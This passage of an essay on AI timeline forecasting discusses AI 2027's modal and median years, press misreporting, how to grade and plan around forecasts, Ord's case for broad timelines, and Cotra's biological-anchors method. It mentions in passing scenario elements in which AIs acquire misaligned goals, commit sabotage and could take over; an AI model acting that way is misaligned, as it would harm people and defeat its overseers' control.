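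A footnote can't do much to correct a title, though. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes Kokotajlo as predicting AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Kokotajlo has said he explained the difference between his mode and his median to the journalist, but a reader couldn't tell from that sentence that the two differed.

One reader, in an online discussion of Ord's essay, thought it slightly dishonest to set the story in 2027 when the forecasters' medians were 2028 and 2031. The reader argued that the story should have taken place in 2029 or 2030, because if 2027 passes quietly, many people will conclude that the forecasters are always wrong and ignore the warning.

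Lifland replied that a forecaster may use the modal year if they say it is the mode and it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of their forecast. On Alexander's estimate, 2027 narrowly passes. The invented forecaster from earlier would also narrowly pass, with a 16% chance of arrival by the modal date, but a slightly more skewed forecast would fail. Lifland conceded that he could reasonably have pushed for a year between his own view and Kokotajlo's. He had also given some weight to the argument that people needed to hear how soon drastic change might come.

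Lifland's rule protects only people who read the footnotes. The critic was worried about people who don't, and newspaper coverage soon showed that this worry was justified.

### The delay in the newspapers

When AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025, *The Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". It and other papers had compared the old modal year with a single run of the new model that used Lifland's parameters. The group corrected them in January 2026 and listed further mistakes. *The Washington Post* had compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians, and *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the group was once confident about 2027.

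Kokotajlo's forecasts for AGI had moved later. His modal year went from 2027 to 2028, and his median went from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Comparing the old mode with the new median exaggerates the delay, making it look like three and a half years.

The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode prominently. It changed its website to show Kokotajlo's parameters by default. In November, it had also added a note to the start of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was the modal year.

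### Why adding up the likeliest steps ends too early

Another reader defended the choice of 2027 by comparing the scenario with a project plan. Someone may expect a project to take six months but list only four months of steps, leaving the other two for delays they can't identify in advance. A story set in 2030 would also have needed delays, each with an invented cause.

The comparison also shows how a forecaster can go wrong by adding up the steps of a story to get a date. Suppose human-level AI requires five successive advances. The time each one takes is independent of the others and follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 year and a σ of 0.8. The most likely time for a single step is then e^(−0.64), or about 0.53 years, and five of those add up to about 2.6 years.

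| | One step | Five times one step | True figure for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.53 years | 2.6 years | about 5.4 years |
| Median | 1 year | 5 years | about 6.3 years |
| Mean | 1.38 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |

Adding the modes of the five steps gives 2.6 years, but the chance of completing them all by then is only about 1%. A step that would most likely take half a year can finish at most half a year early, but it can easily run two years over. With five steps, at least one will probably run late, and the others can't make up the time. Adding the medians also gives too early a date, with about a one in four chance of finishing by then. Of the three, only the means can be added to get the matching figure for the total.

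The error shrinks if the steps tend to be fast or slow together, for example because they all depend on the supply of chips. If they moved in perfect unison, the total would have a mode of 2.6 years and a median of 5, the same as simple addition gives. Advances in AI probably fall between the two cases.

*AI 2027* starts from Kokotajlo's overall median and fits the events to it, instead of adding up modes to find a year. When a reader raised the problem, Lifland answered that by "mode" he and his coauthors meant the most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive. In writing the events, they had mixed what seemed most likely at each point with what made the whole scenario plausible.

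Lifland and his co-authors had a good reason not to choose the most likely event every time. He gave AXRP the example of a drastic event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome will leave it out every month, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years.

This mistake can make a story too slow. A writer who asks each month whether the next breakthrough will happen, and always answers "probably not", never reaches it. Adding up modes, meaning the most likely time to each breakthrough, makes the story too fast. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should probably have contained more surprises, although critics could have pointed to each one as unlikely.

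### What the detail costs

Adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, because the story comes true only if all of its details do. If each of ten details has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, the story has about an 11% chance of coming true. With twenty such details, the chance is about 1%.

Some of the details in *AI 2027* were much less certain than that. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the goals that the AIs end up with in the story. The team had to choose some goals to continue the story, and any specific choice would have been unlikely. In the story, the AIs take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans, but the team thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from under three months to five years.

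The details can also make the story more persuasive even as they make it less likely. Lifland says that people find a scenario more real and more pressing than an abstract argument, and that this was one reason for writing it. The best protection is to judge the broad claims separately from the details. Someone can give a high probability to AI automating programming before the rest of AI research, and almost none to a company catching its AI committing sabotage in September 2027. Lifland says the authors chose the outcomes they thought most likely on broad questions, such as misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in details they knew were improbable.

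It is hard to say what kind of best guess a scenario is. Kokotajlo first published his 2021 essay as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, but whole histories have no median because, unlike dates, they don't come in order. In the essay, he described the scenario more carefully, as one for which he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible.

He also asked anyone who later criticized him for its mistakes to show a forecast they had made in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair way to compare two scenario writers, but it is less fair to people who made vaguer forecasts because they thought the details were unknowable. Their forecasts may be more reliable, even though they contain less to check.

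### Grading the scenario

Some forecasters write a detailed scenario, wait, and check whether events are following it. If so, they estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and stretch or compress the rest of its timeline to match.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reported that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. AI agents had appeared but struggled to find many users, while coding agents were starting to change programmers' work. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a more generous assessment by an outside reader in autumn 2025, had put events only about a month behind the scenario.

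| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best American AI, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 4 months |
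| China merges its AI projects | starts in mid-2026 | no sign by August 2026 |

The authors then used the 65% to work out new dates. In the story, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, between about 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so they adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

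These dates depend heavily on how the grades are averaged. The authors averaged by category and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors thought computing power deserved less weight because they are less sure what AI can do with a given amount of it. That is reasonable, but another grader could have weighted every prediction equally and reported a much faster pace.

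Some of the individual grades were also ambiguous. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 104% of the pace predicted by the group's original model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the graph published with the scenario, which contained a mistake. The group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the start of 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year was therefore about what it had originally assumed for the start, and the scenario got a poor grade even though AI had become more useful. AI Futures Project concedes that the grade is arguably too harsh.

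By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70 to 90%. Progress may have sped up, but they had also removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two grades aren't directly comparable. They thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, and the next one, "China Wakes Up", less accurate. Their largest error among the measured predictions was about public attention to AI, although they suspected that they had chosen a poor survey to measure it. Small differences in the grade still had large effects, since lowering the pace from 75 to 60% would move the Automated Coder from mid-2027 to early 2028.

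Describing progress as a single pace also assumes that reality is following the same path at a different speed. As far as the authors can tell, China hasn't begun to merge its AI projects, so that part of the scenario can't be described as 75% complete. Successful predictions so far also can't confirm the most important part of the scenario, in which AI begins to speed up its own development in 2027. The authors based their predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, and warned that their guesses for 2027 were much less reliable. In February they doubted that they would know by the end of 2026 whether the speedup would happen in 2027.

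### Two endings and a plan

The authors first wrote the ending in which the companies race on, because it seemed the most plausible continuation. For the second, they went back to the committee's decision and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The slowdown ending is therefore a best guess at what happens if things go well. They found it harder to write and had to assume some luck. Even in that ending, the people in charge can't be confident that their safety measures will work.

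AXRP's interview gives two reasons for including a second ending. The authors wanted to show which decisions separate success from disaster, and they worried that a single ending would make them look too certain. But the two endings aren't a probability distribution, and because they share every event up to October 2027, they don't show how unsure the authors were about the date. The slowdown ending also isn't a recommendation, and the authors say they don't endorse many of the choices in it.

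In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that looks much like *AI 2027* but recommends a policy rather than making a forecast. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of in 2030, as it would have without the agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) correctly reported it as a proposal for a delay, but a reader who knows only the two titles could easily conclude that the group has moved its forecast back by thirteen years.

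The authors don't expect Plan A to happen. They give it or something like it a 5 to 20% chance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow the plan. At the time of the interview, his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

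In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that the exercise assumes America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves realistically and tries to thwart America when it has reason to. The assumption about America is not a prediction, but the rest of the scenario includes predictions that critics can dispute, such as whether China would accept the deal and whether inspectors could find 98.5% of the world's existing AI chips.

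The group chose the length of the delay by weighing risks. If AI advances too quickly, nobody has time to make it safe. If it advances too slowly, the agreement may collapse, as arms treaties have, or a country may build a dangerous AI in secret. The group estimates that a country would need more than a decade to build one with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed. These arguments support a delay of a decade or two, but not 2040 in particular. Alexander says that superintelligence follows soon after 2040 only for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if trustworthy AIs advise it.

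## The case for giving a range instead of a date

A scenario has to take place in some year, and a median is a single year, so readers of either tend to remember one date. Toby Ord thinks nobody has enough evidence to justify one. In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, which discusses Kokotajlo's forecast, he argues that people should hold broad timelines, with the probability spread over decades, rather than short or long ones.

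### Two premises about experts

Ord's first premise is that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to defend a narrow range. In February 2025, Amodei thought AI equivalent to a country full of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030, while Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. If two people are equally well placed to judge, each will be closer to the truth about half the time, so neither can treat the other's view as very unlikely. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can weigh all their evidence properly.

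The second premise is that the experts themselves are unsure. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a lot and had the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts. The research group Epoch AI collected leading forecasts that year, and in each one the 10% and 90% dates were at least 50 years apart. Ord thinks averaging the three experts' curves would be a reasonable choice for a reader.

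An invented example shows how much each premise contributes. Take the earlier forecaster, whose waiting time has a median of 10 years and a σ of 1, and add two more with the same σ and medians of 4 and 25 years. Someone who trusts all three equally averages their curves. On the logarithmic scale, the variance (σ²) of the result is

average variance within each forecast + variance between their centres = 1 + 0.56 = 1.56.

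Nearly two-thirds of the spread comes from the forecasters' own uncertainty and the rest from their disagreement. The combined 80% interval runs from 2 to 50 years, compared with 2.8 to 36 for the first forecaster alone. If all three had been much more confident, with a σ of 0.25, disagreement would have accounted for 90% of the variance. For forecasts like the ones Ord cites, then, the forecasters' own uncertainty is probably a bigger reason to give a range than their disagreement is.

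Some of the disagreement among experts about when AGI will arrive is less real than it looks. In 80,000 Hours' table of five expert groups, the date by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving ranges from 2026, for the heads of AI companies, to the late 2040s, for a panel of superforecasters (people with excellent records on political questions). But the panel answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the company heads answered in 2025, without a clear definition of AGI. Views have also moved closer together. Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner, who points out that "long timelines" once meant no sign of AGI for at least 30 years and now often means 10 or 20.

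Forecasters still disagree after seeing the evidence from 2026. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it automates AI research. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to be head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. Naam, who looked at how OpenAI and Google staff used AI in the same months, thinks the best-known forecasts have predicted too much progress and that the gap is growing. A reader who can't tell which of them is right needs a range that covers both views.

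### Why "four years" misleads

In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI as good as top experts, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, four years away when Ord wrote, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord argues that almost anyone told "four years" would take it to mean three to five.

A listener who expected human-level AI in three to five years would have believed something that Kokotajlo thought was less than 35% likely. He gave a 35% chance to the next US presidential term, from January 2029 to January 2033, which contains that entire period. The listener would also not have known that he gave a 10% chance to arrival within about a year and a 10% chance to a wait of more than 25 years.

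Ord imagines a sharp policymaker finally understanding the forecast to mean that Kokotajlo has no idea when human-level AI will arrive. On this reading, it could come next year or six presidential terms from now, and there is a one in five chance that even this range is wrong. Ord admits that "no idea" understates how much information the probability curve contains, but he thinks it is a much better summary than "four years".

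Single numbers can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. People who worry about AI stress that it could transform the world within a few years, since that would matter enormously. More cautious people reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely than a few. Both statements are true under Ord's distribution.

Giving a single date also puts the forecaster's reputation at risk. A forecaster who names a true median should expect the year to pass without the event half the time. One who names the peak of Kokotajlo's curve should expect this 73% of the time. The public is unlikely to take this into account, and Ord fears that it will write off the forecaster and everyone who shares the forecaster's concerns. He expected some of this in 2027, after so many newspapers had presented *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. The danger has grown since, because Lifland and colleagues now do expect a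 Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down. Their 35 to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 will be easier to defend than a single date if 2027 passes uneventfully, provided people remember the range.

### Ord's own forecast

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, a wait of 12 years, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years. The late side of the interval is longer even on a logarithmic scale, because 100 years is more than eight times the median wait, while 3 years is a quarter of it.

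Few outcomes could embarrass someone who gives a range like that, since only arrival before about 2029 or after about 2126 would fall outside it, and most of today's readers won't live to check the later date. But a distribution can still be scored by how much probability it gave to what happened, and one that is too wide can score worse than a narrower one. Suppose the invented forecaster, with a median of 10 years and a σ of 1, is compared with a more confident one who has the same median and a σ of 0.5. The confident forecaster gives twice as much probability to arrival in year 10, while the unsure forecaster gives 4.4 times as much to arrival in year 3. The confident forecaster scores better for any arrival between about 5 and 20 years.

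Ord gives a median date, but he objects to quoting such a date by itself. He complains that others do this to Kokotajlo, and anyone who quotes only "Ord: 2038" does the same to him. When a reader asked what to tell friends who don't think in distributions, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out human-level AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This describes two points of the distribution in ordinary words, and Tom Adamczewski also recommends giving two points rather than one when reporting survey results. Another reader proposed giving the 25%, 50% and 75% dates, as American universities do with the test scores of admitted students. The first reader doubted this would help, because most people they knew would find three numbers more confusing than two.

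### Humility doesn't choose the centre

Someone who decides to be less certain about when human-level AI will arrive still has to choose a year to center their uncertainty on. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this objection through an imaginary dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where he criticizes the use of Cotra's 2020 report as a fallback for anyone unsure of their own views. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky expected it sooner but declined to name a year.

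A character called Humbali tells Yudkowsky that, since he might be wrong, he should move his forecast towards the report's. Yudkowsky puts more probability into fewer years, so his distribution has lower entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Humbali concludes that self-doubt should push Yudkowsky towards higher entropy and therefore towards a later median.

Yudkowsky answers that the same argument would justify a much later date. Humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so a person who knew nothing else might guess that it would take about 50,000 more. That forecast has far more entropy than Cotra's, but it implies a chance of around 99% that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. Humbali then assumes his date instead of deriving it from uncertainty. He claims that a median of about 30 years reflects the most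 uncertainty anyone can have, because a later median would imply too much confidence that AGI is far off and an earlier one too much confidence that it is near.

The mathematics bears Yudkowsky out. For the lognormal curves used here,

entropy = ln(median × σ) + 1.42.

Doubling the median raises the entropy by exactly as much as doubling σ, so a forecaster told to "be less certain" could do either. If the invented forecaster keeps the median at 10 years and raises σ from 1 to 1.5, the chance of a wait longer than 40 years rises from 8% to 18%. The chance of arrival within two years also rises, from 5% to 14%, so this kind of added uncertainty is no reason to relax.

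Ord takes his centre from what experts believe, not from entropy, so he avoids Humbali's mistake. But the objection still applies, because the centre depends on which experts he counts. In the example with medians of 4, 10 and 25 years, the averaged curve has a median of 10. Replacing the forecaster whose median is 25 with a second whose median is 4 lowers the averaged median to 5.4 years, while the 80% interval still stretches from 1.3 to 22 years. Both timelines are broad, but the first median is almost twice the second. The same question of whom to count comes up in the dialogue, where Yudkowsky asks whether he should defer to people on the street, and Humbali, appalled, says he means the people he spends time with.

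Evidence about the direction of past errors can justify moving the centre of a forecast, unlike a general worry about being wrong. Yudkowsky shifts his expectations a little later because events have tended to move more slowly than he guessed. More recent evidence favours a shift earlier. Todd found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all underestimated progress over the 18 months to October 2026, and that only the heads of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic. Earlier in 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded that a timeline centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Anyone who took Humbali's advice in 2021 moved towards a date that most forecasters have since abandoned.

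In the August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, Halstead listed "unknown unknowns" as a reason to move the median later, and cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland had better grounds for moving his own date later, since the same adjustment had improved his forecast with the previous model. Halstead also had some reason to do so, because the steps people forget when planning a project usually delay it. Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic surprised them all in the opposite direction, toward earlier dates.

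### A range as an excuse

Ord expects that many ministers who hear that AI could arrive next year or in 25 years will pick the date that suits the budget. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also find "no eruption" credible. The mayor is right that the volcano probably won't erupt, but still has to prepare in case it does. Ord has since added that a town facing an eruption either within a year or after ten years needs an evacuation plan for the first case and earthworks to divert the lava for the second.

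80,000 Hours makes the same point with an analogy. If 30% of experts expected an aeroplane to explode, nobody would treat the lack of consensus as a reason to board it.

Officials may also decide to wait until the experts agree, which in effect means choosing a crude response. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only the crudest responses will be available.

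This is hard to fault as an account of what officials ought to do. It won't stop them from choosing a convenient date, and a bare "we don't know" probably makes that easier. But a published median wouldn't stop them either, since a minister who dislikes Kokotajlo's 2030 can quote Erdil's 2045. A probability that human-level AI will arrive during the minister's own time in office is harder to dodge.

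### Does planning need a central date?

Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by US presidential term:

| Presidential term | Chance that the AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The second row is the most likely and contains the median, but a planner who treated it as settled would have a 65% chance of being wrong. There is a 28% chance that the AI would arrive before the plans were ready, and a 37% chance that it would arrive later, in which case the planner would have passed up work that needed the extra years.

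Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects. The first produces a benefit of 1 immediately. The second produces a benefit of 3 after five years, but only if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. If the median arrival time is four years and the chance of arrival within five years is 55%, the second project has an expected benefit of 3 × 0.45 = 1.35, so the foundation should choose it. A planner who treats the median as a certain date will assume that AI will arrive a year before the second project can produce its benefit, value that project at 0 and fund the first.

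The planner can also make the opposite mistake. If the median were six years, the planner would value the second project at the full 3 and ignore the risk that it comes too late.

| Chance of arrival within five years | Value of the second project | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord's estimate) | 2.4 | Second |
| 55% | 1.35 | Second |
| 67% | 1 | Equal |
| 85% | 0.45 | First |

The foundation needs the probability of arrival by year five, which can't be calculated from the median alone. Two forecasts with the same median of four years should lead it to fund different projects if their spreads differ enough. If one has a σ of 1, the chance of arrival by year five is 59% and the second project is worth 1.24. If the other has a σ of 0.3, the chance is 77% and the project is worth only 0.69.

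The November forecasts make long projects look worse. Anyone who gives top-expert-dominating AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 presumably gives it well over 67% within five years. But those forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing down, and a foundation can't assume that. Suppose it accepts an 85% chance within five years if nobody slows down, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay such AI beyond that period. The overall chance of arrival within five years falls to 0.7 × 85%, or about 60%, and the second project is worth 1.2 again.

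### Hedging towards early arrival

Most planners can divide their money among several projects. Ord thinks they should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He calls this hedging, which he distinguishes from betting everything on an early date.

A simple model shows the difference. Assume that a planner can spend on preparing for early or for late arrival, and that each doubling of either budget adds the same benefit. Let *p* be the chance of early arrival and *w* the value of preparation for that case relative to the other. The best share to spend on early arrival is

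*p* × *w* ÷ (*p* × *w* + 1 − *p*).

If human-level AI has a 28% chance of arriving in the current presidential term, and preparation is equally valuable whether it arrives then or later, the share of spending that goes to preparing for early arrival is 28%. If preparing for early arrival does twice as much good, the share rises to 44%. A planner who treated arrival in the next term as certain would spend nothing on preparing for arrival in the current one.

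How large *w* should be depends on the work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If it happens by 2027, the danger of AI taking over is greater, and each person's contribution counts for more because few people will have worked on the risks. With more time, people who want to reduce that danger can train researchers and learn what works. The note reports that the effective altruism community, which provides much of this effort, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Over eight years, that would multiply its size by between two and six.

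The note tentatively concludes that attempts to prevent a takeover achieve most if human-level AI is 2 to 10 years away. Researchers who can start now should give more weight to the early end of that range, and funders to the late end, because tens of billions of dollars can't be spent usefully in a hurry. Work on other problems, such as preventing small groups from seizing power, probably achieves most if AI takes more than a decade. The note is presented as rough research, and its figures depend on guesses about matters such as China's future influence. Still, it undermines the common assumption that *w* is always greater than 1.

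Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge far too little against early arrival. People who already work on AI risk hedge a great deal, and he suspects that some have gone further and are betting on early arrival.

### The case for long projects

Ord advises those people to stop ruling out work that takes five years or more. He used to think he had no time to write another book, because planning one, finding a publisher, writing it and waiting for it to have an effect takes about five years. But he sees only a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He had the same worry before he wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, and is glad he ignored it.

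Ord's other examples take even longer. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it has more than 10,000 members. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now employs hundreds of people. These successes were picked in hindsight, and a fair estimate of what long projects achieve would include the organisations that closed and the fields that never grew. But the argument only requires that some long projects achieve several times as much as the alternatives, which seems a safe assumption.

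Long projects also have to suit a changed world. If transformative AI comes in 2035, Ord expects the US to have a president nobody can now predict, and perhaps different leading AI companies. China may have built its own chip industry, helped by American export controls, and unemployment could have turned the public against AI. He therefore advises, for example, spending less time on the daily AI news and being slower to compromise one's values to please whoever currently runs governments and companies.

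On the other hand, Ord accepts that because few people work on AI safety and governance today, an extra person now may achieve more than one who arrives when the field is crowded. If that doubles the value of immediate work in the two-project example, the first project is worth 2, compared with 1.35 for the second. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI.

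### When one date is enough

A median is enough to show whether a forecaster now expects a development sooner or later than before. Two weeks after Ord's essay appeared, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and readers could tell from the medians alone that he now expected faster progress. A median is also enough for a reader who already knows the shape of the probability distribution. If the wait is lognormal with a σ of 1, the 10% date always comes at 0.28 times the median wait and the 90% date at 3.6 times.

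Sometimes a planner has no choice but to pick one date, such as the year by which a power grid must be secure against attacks by advanced AI. The right date then depends on what it costs to miss. If each year of being late costs *a* and each year of being early costs *b*, the expected cost is lowest at the date by which the chance of arrival is

*b* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If preparing too early and preparing too late are equally bad, the best date to plan for is the median. If preparing too late is three times as bad, the best date is the one with a 25% chance of AI arriving by then. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, that was about 2028, two years before his median.

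Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind for AI safety work. It accepts Ord's case for broad timelines but suggests acting on roughly the 30% date, partly because people who prepare for early arrival can switch to longer plans if nothing happens, while those who prepare for late arrival can't recover the lost time. By the formula above, the 30% date is right if being ready a year late is about 2.3 times as bad as being ready a year early.

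Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, and it fails for the foundation with two projects. The 30% date in Kokotajlo's forecast was early 2029, so under the rule anything that takes five years would be worth nothing. Delaney also thinks that staff at the leading AI companies should plan for very early dates and students still at school for later ones, even if they share a forecast.

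## The case for naming no year

A foundation choosing between projects needs to know the chance that AI will arrive within five years, and Delaney's rule requires a 30% date. Some people who have thought hard about AI won't supply either. Some have a forecast but think it is too wide to sum up as a year, and others won't state any probabilities. Yudkowsky, the best-known person to decline, once wrote an essay criticizing people who refuse to estimate at all.

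### Two meanings of "I don't know"

Yudkowsky's *I don't know* (2006) is an edited online chat about how many apples are on a tree that neither person has seen. The other person thinks the right answer is "I don't know", while Yudkowsky says 10 to 1,000. He would also bet a dollar to win a million that the tree has fewer than 20 apples, so he must think the chance is better than about one in a million, even if he doesn't admit it. He complains that people who say "I don't know" usually then do whatever they like, without admitting to themselves what they have guessed. Saying it to a boss who punishes wrong guesses can be prudent, but the boss will then plan without the employee's information.

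One commenter defended "I don't know" as shorthand for "I know too little to be worth your time". Someone who thinks a box weighs between 10 and 50 pounds might say they don't know its weight. But if they learn that a courier accepts anything up to 70 pounds, they know enough to say whether the courier will take it. In the same way, a forecaster who can't name a year for human-level AI may still be able to tell a ministry whether it is likely to arrive before the ministry's three-year plan ends.

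Another commenter pointed out that a single probability doesn't show how firmly someone holds it. A trader might offer to buy a bet on Hillary Clinton winning the 2008 election at 23 and sell it at 29, but quote 8 and 44 for a bet on reviving a frozen person by 2040, with the wider gap reflecting more doubt about the right odds.

In a separate forum exchange, a critic accused Yudkowsky of hypocrisy because he said he didn't know when an intelligence explosion would happen. A defender replied that the essay criticises people who refuse to assign probabilities at all, not those who spread probability over many years, which the defender called the technical way to say "I don't know". The defender also recalled Yudkowsky saying that he split his planning effort about evenly between arrival before and after roughly 2040. Ord's broad timeline is an "I don't know" of this kind. So is the view of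 a commenter on one of Cotra's forecasts, who would find it strange if AGI were much more than 70 years away, but not if it were 1, 10 or 60.

### Yudkowsky's reasons

By 2021 Yudkowsky was refusing to give even a median year. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he says he has never tried to force his brain to produce one, and he calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He fears that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions, and that he would then rely on the words. He also worries about voicing his feelings on the subject, because in his experience timelines are bad for people's mental health and others seem to cope with them less well than he does.

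Cotra's experience gives the first reason some support. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she wrote that choosing the numbers was fraught and stressful, and that her earlier answers would have differed meaningfully from day to day. But a forecaster can reduce that variation by answering on several days and averaging. Nobody can check whether the unspoken intuitions are any steadier. Yudkowsky's position in 2021 is also in some tension with his 2006 complaint about people who won't admit their guesses to themselves.

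Ord's complaint about years given on their own applies to Cotra's update too. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) announced the update on another forum, and the first commenter asked for a title that mentioned the median and the 15% chance by 2030. But such complaints are a reason to publish more than the year rather than to publish nothing.

The worry about mental health is a reason to keep a number private, but a forecaster can still use a private number to make plans. The same worry also applies to vaguer warnings. In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that a child conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which is almost as upsetting as a date.

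### From Moravec's retina to Cotra's report

Most of the 2021 essay argues against setting a date by estimating the brain's computing power and predicting when computers will match it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec studied the retina, the best-understood part of the brain, and estimated that the whole brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and concluded that strong AI would arrive around then too. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008.

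Yudkowsky answers that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about building minds
- how much computing power an AI needs, given what people know

Yudkowsky argues that AGI will arrive when the computing power available, which is rising, meets the computing power needed, which falls as knowledge grows. Moravec could plot only the computing power available, and biology gives no way to plot how much is needed as knowledge grows. Yudkowsky adds that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. A machine may differ from a brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses energy.

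Later forecasters tried other quantities. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023. Another forecaster added up all the computation in animal brains over evolution, got about 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AGI was far off.

The most elaborate attempt was the report that Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, her method treats computing power as a key bottleneck, so that she could replace "when will we build it?" with a question about something measurable. Astral Codex Ten sets out the steps:

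1. Estimate the brain's speed. Cotra used about 10¹⁵ operations per second, from a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. She assumed that engineers would do ten times worse than nature, so the AI would need 10¹⁶.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. She made six estimates and weighted them by plausibility.
3. Allow for better algorithms. She assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years.
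4. Work out the cost. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, and she expected the price to halve every two and a half years.
5. Estimate what the biggest project could spend. She assumed $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years after that, up to about 1% of a country's GDP.
6. Find the year in which the budget covers the cost.

| Basis of the training estimate | Operations needed | Weight |
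|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, learning from tasks of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| The same, with tasks of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| The same, with tasks of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| What a human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All the computation in animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| The human genome, treated as the network's settings | 10³³ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that every estimate is too low. At 2020 prices, 10³³ operations would have cost $10 quadrillion, far more money than exists. Combining everything gave the median of 2052.

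### The dispute over the method

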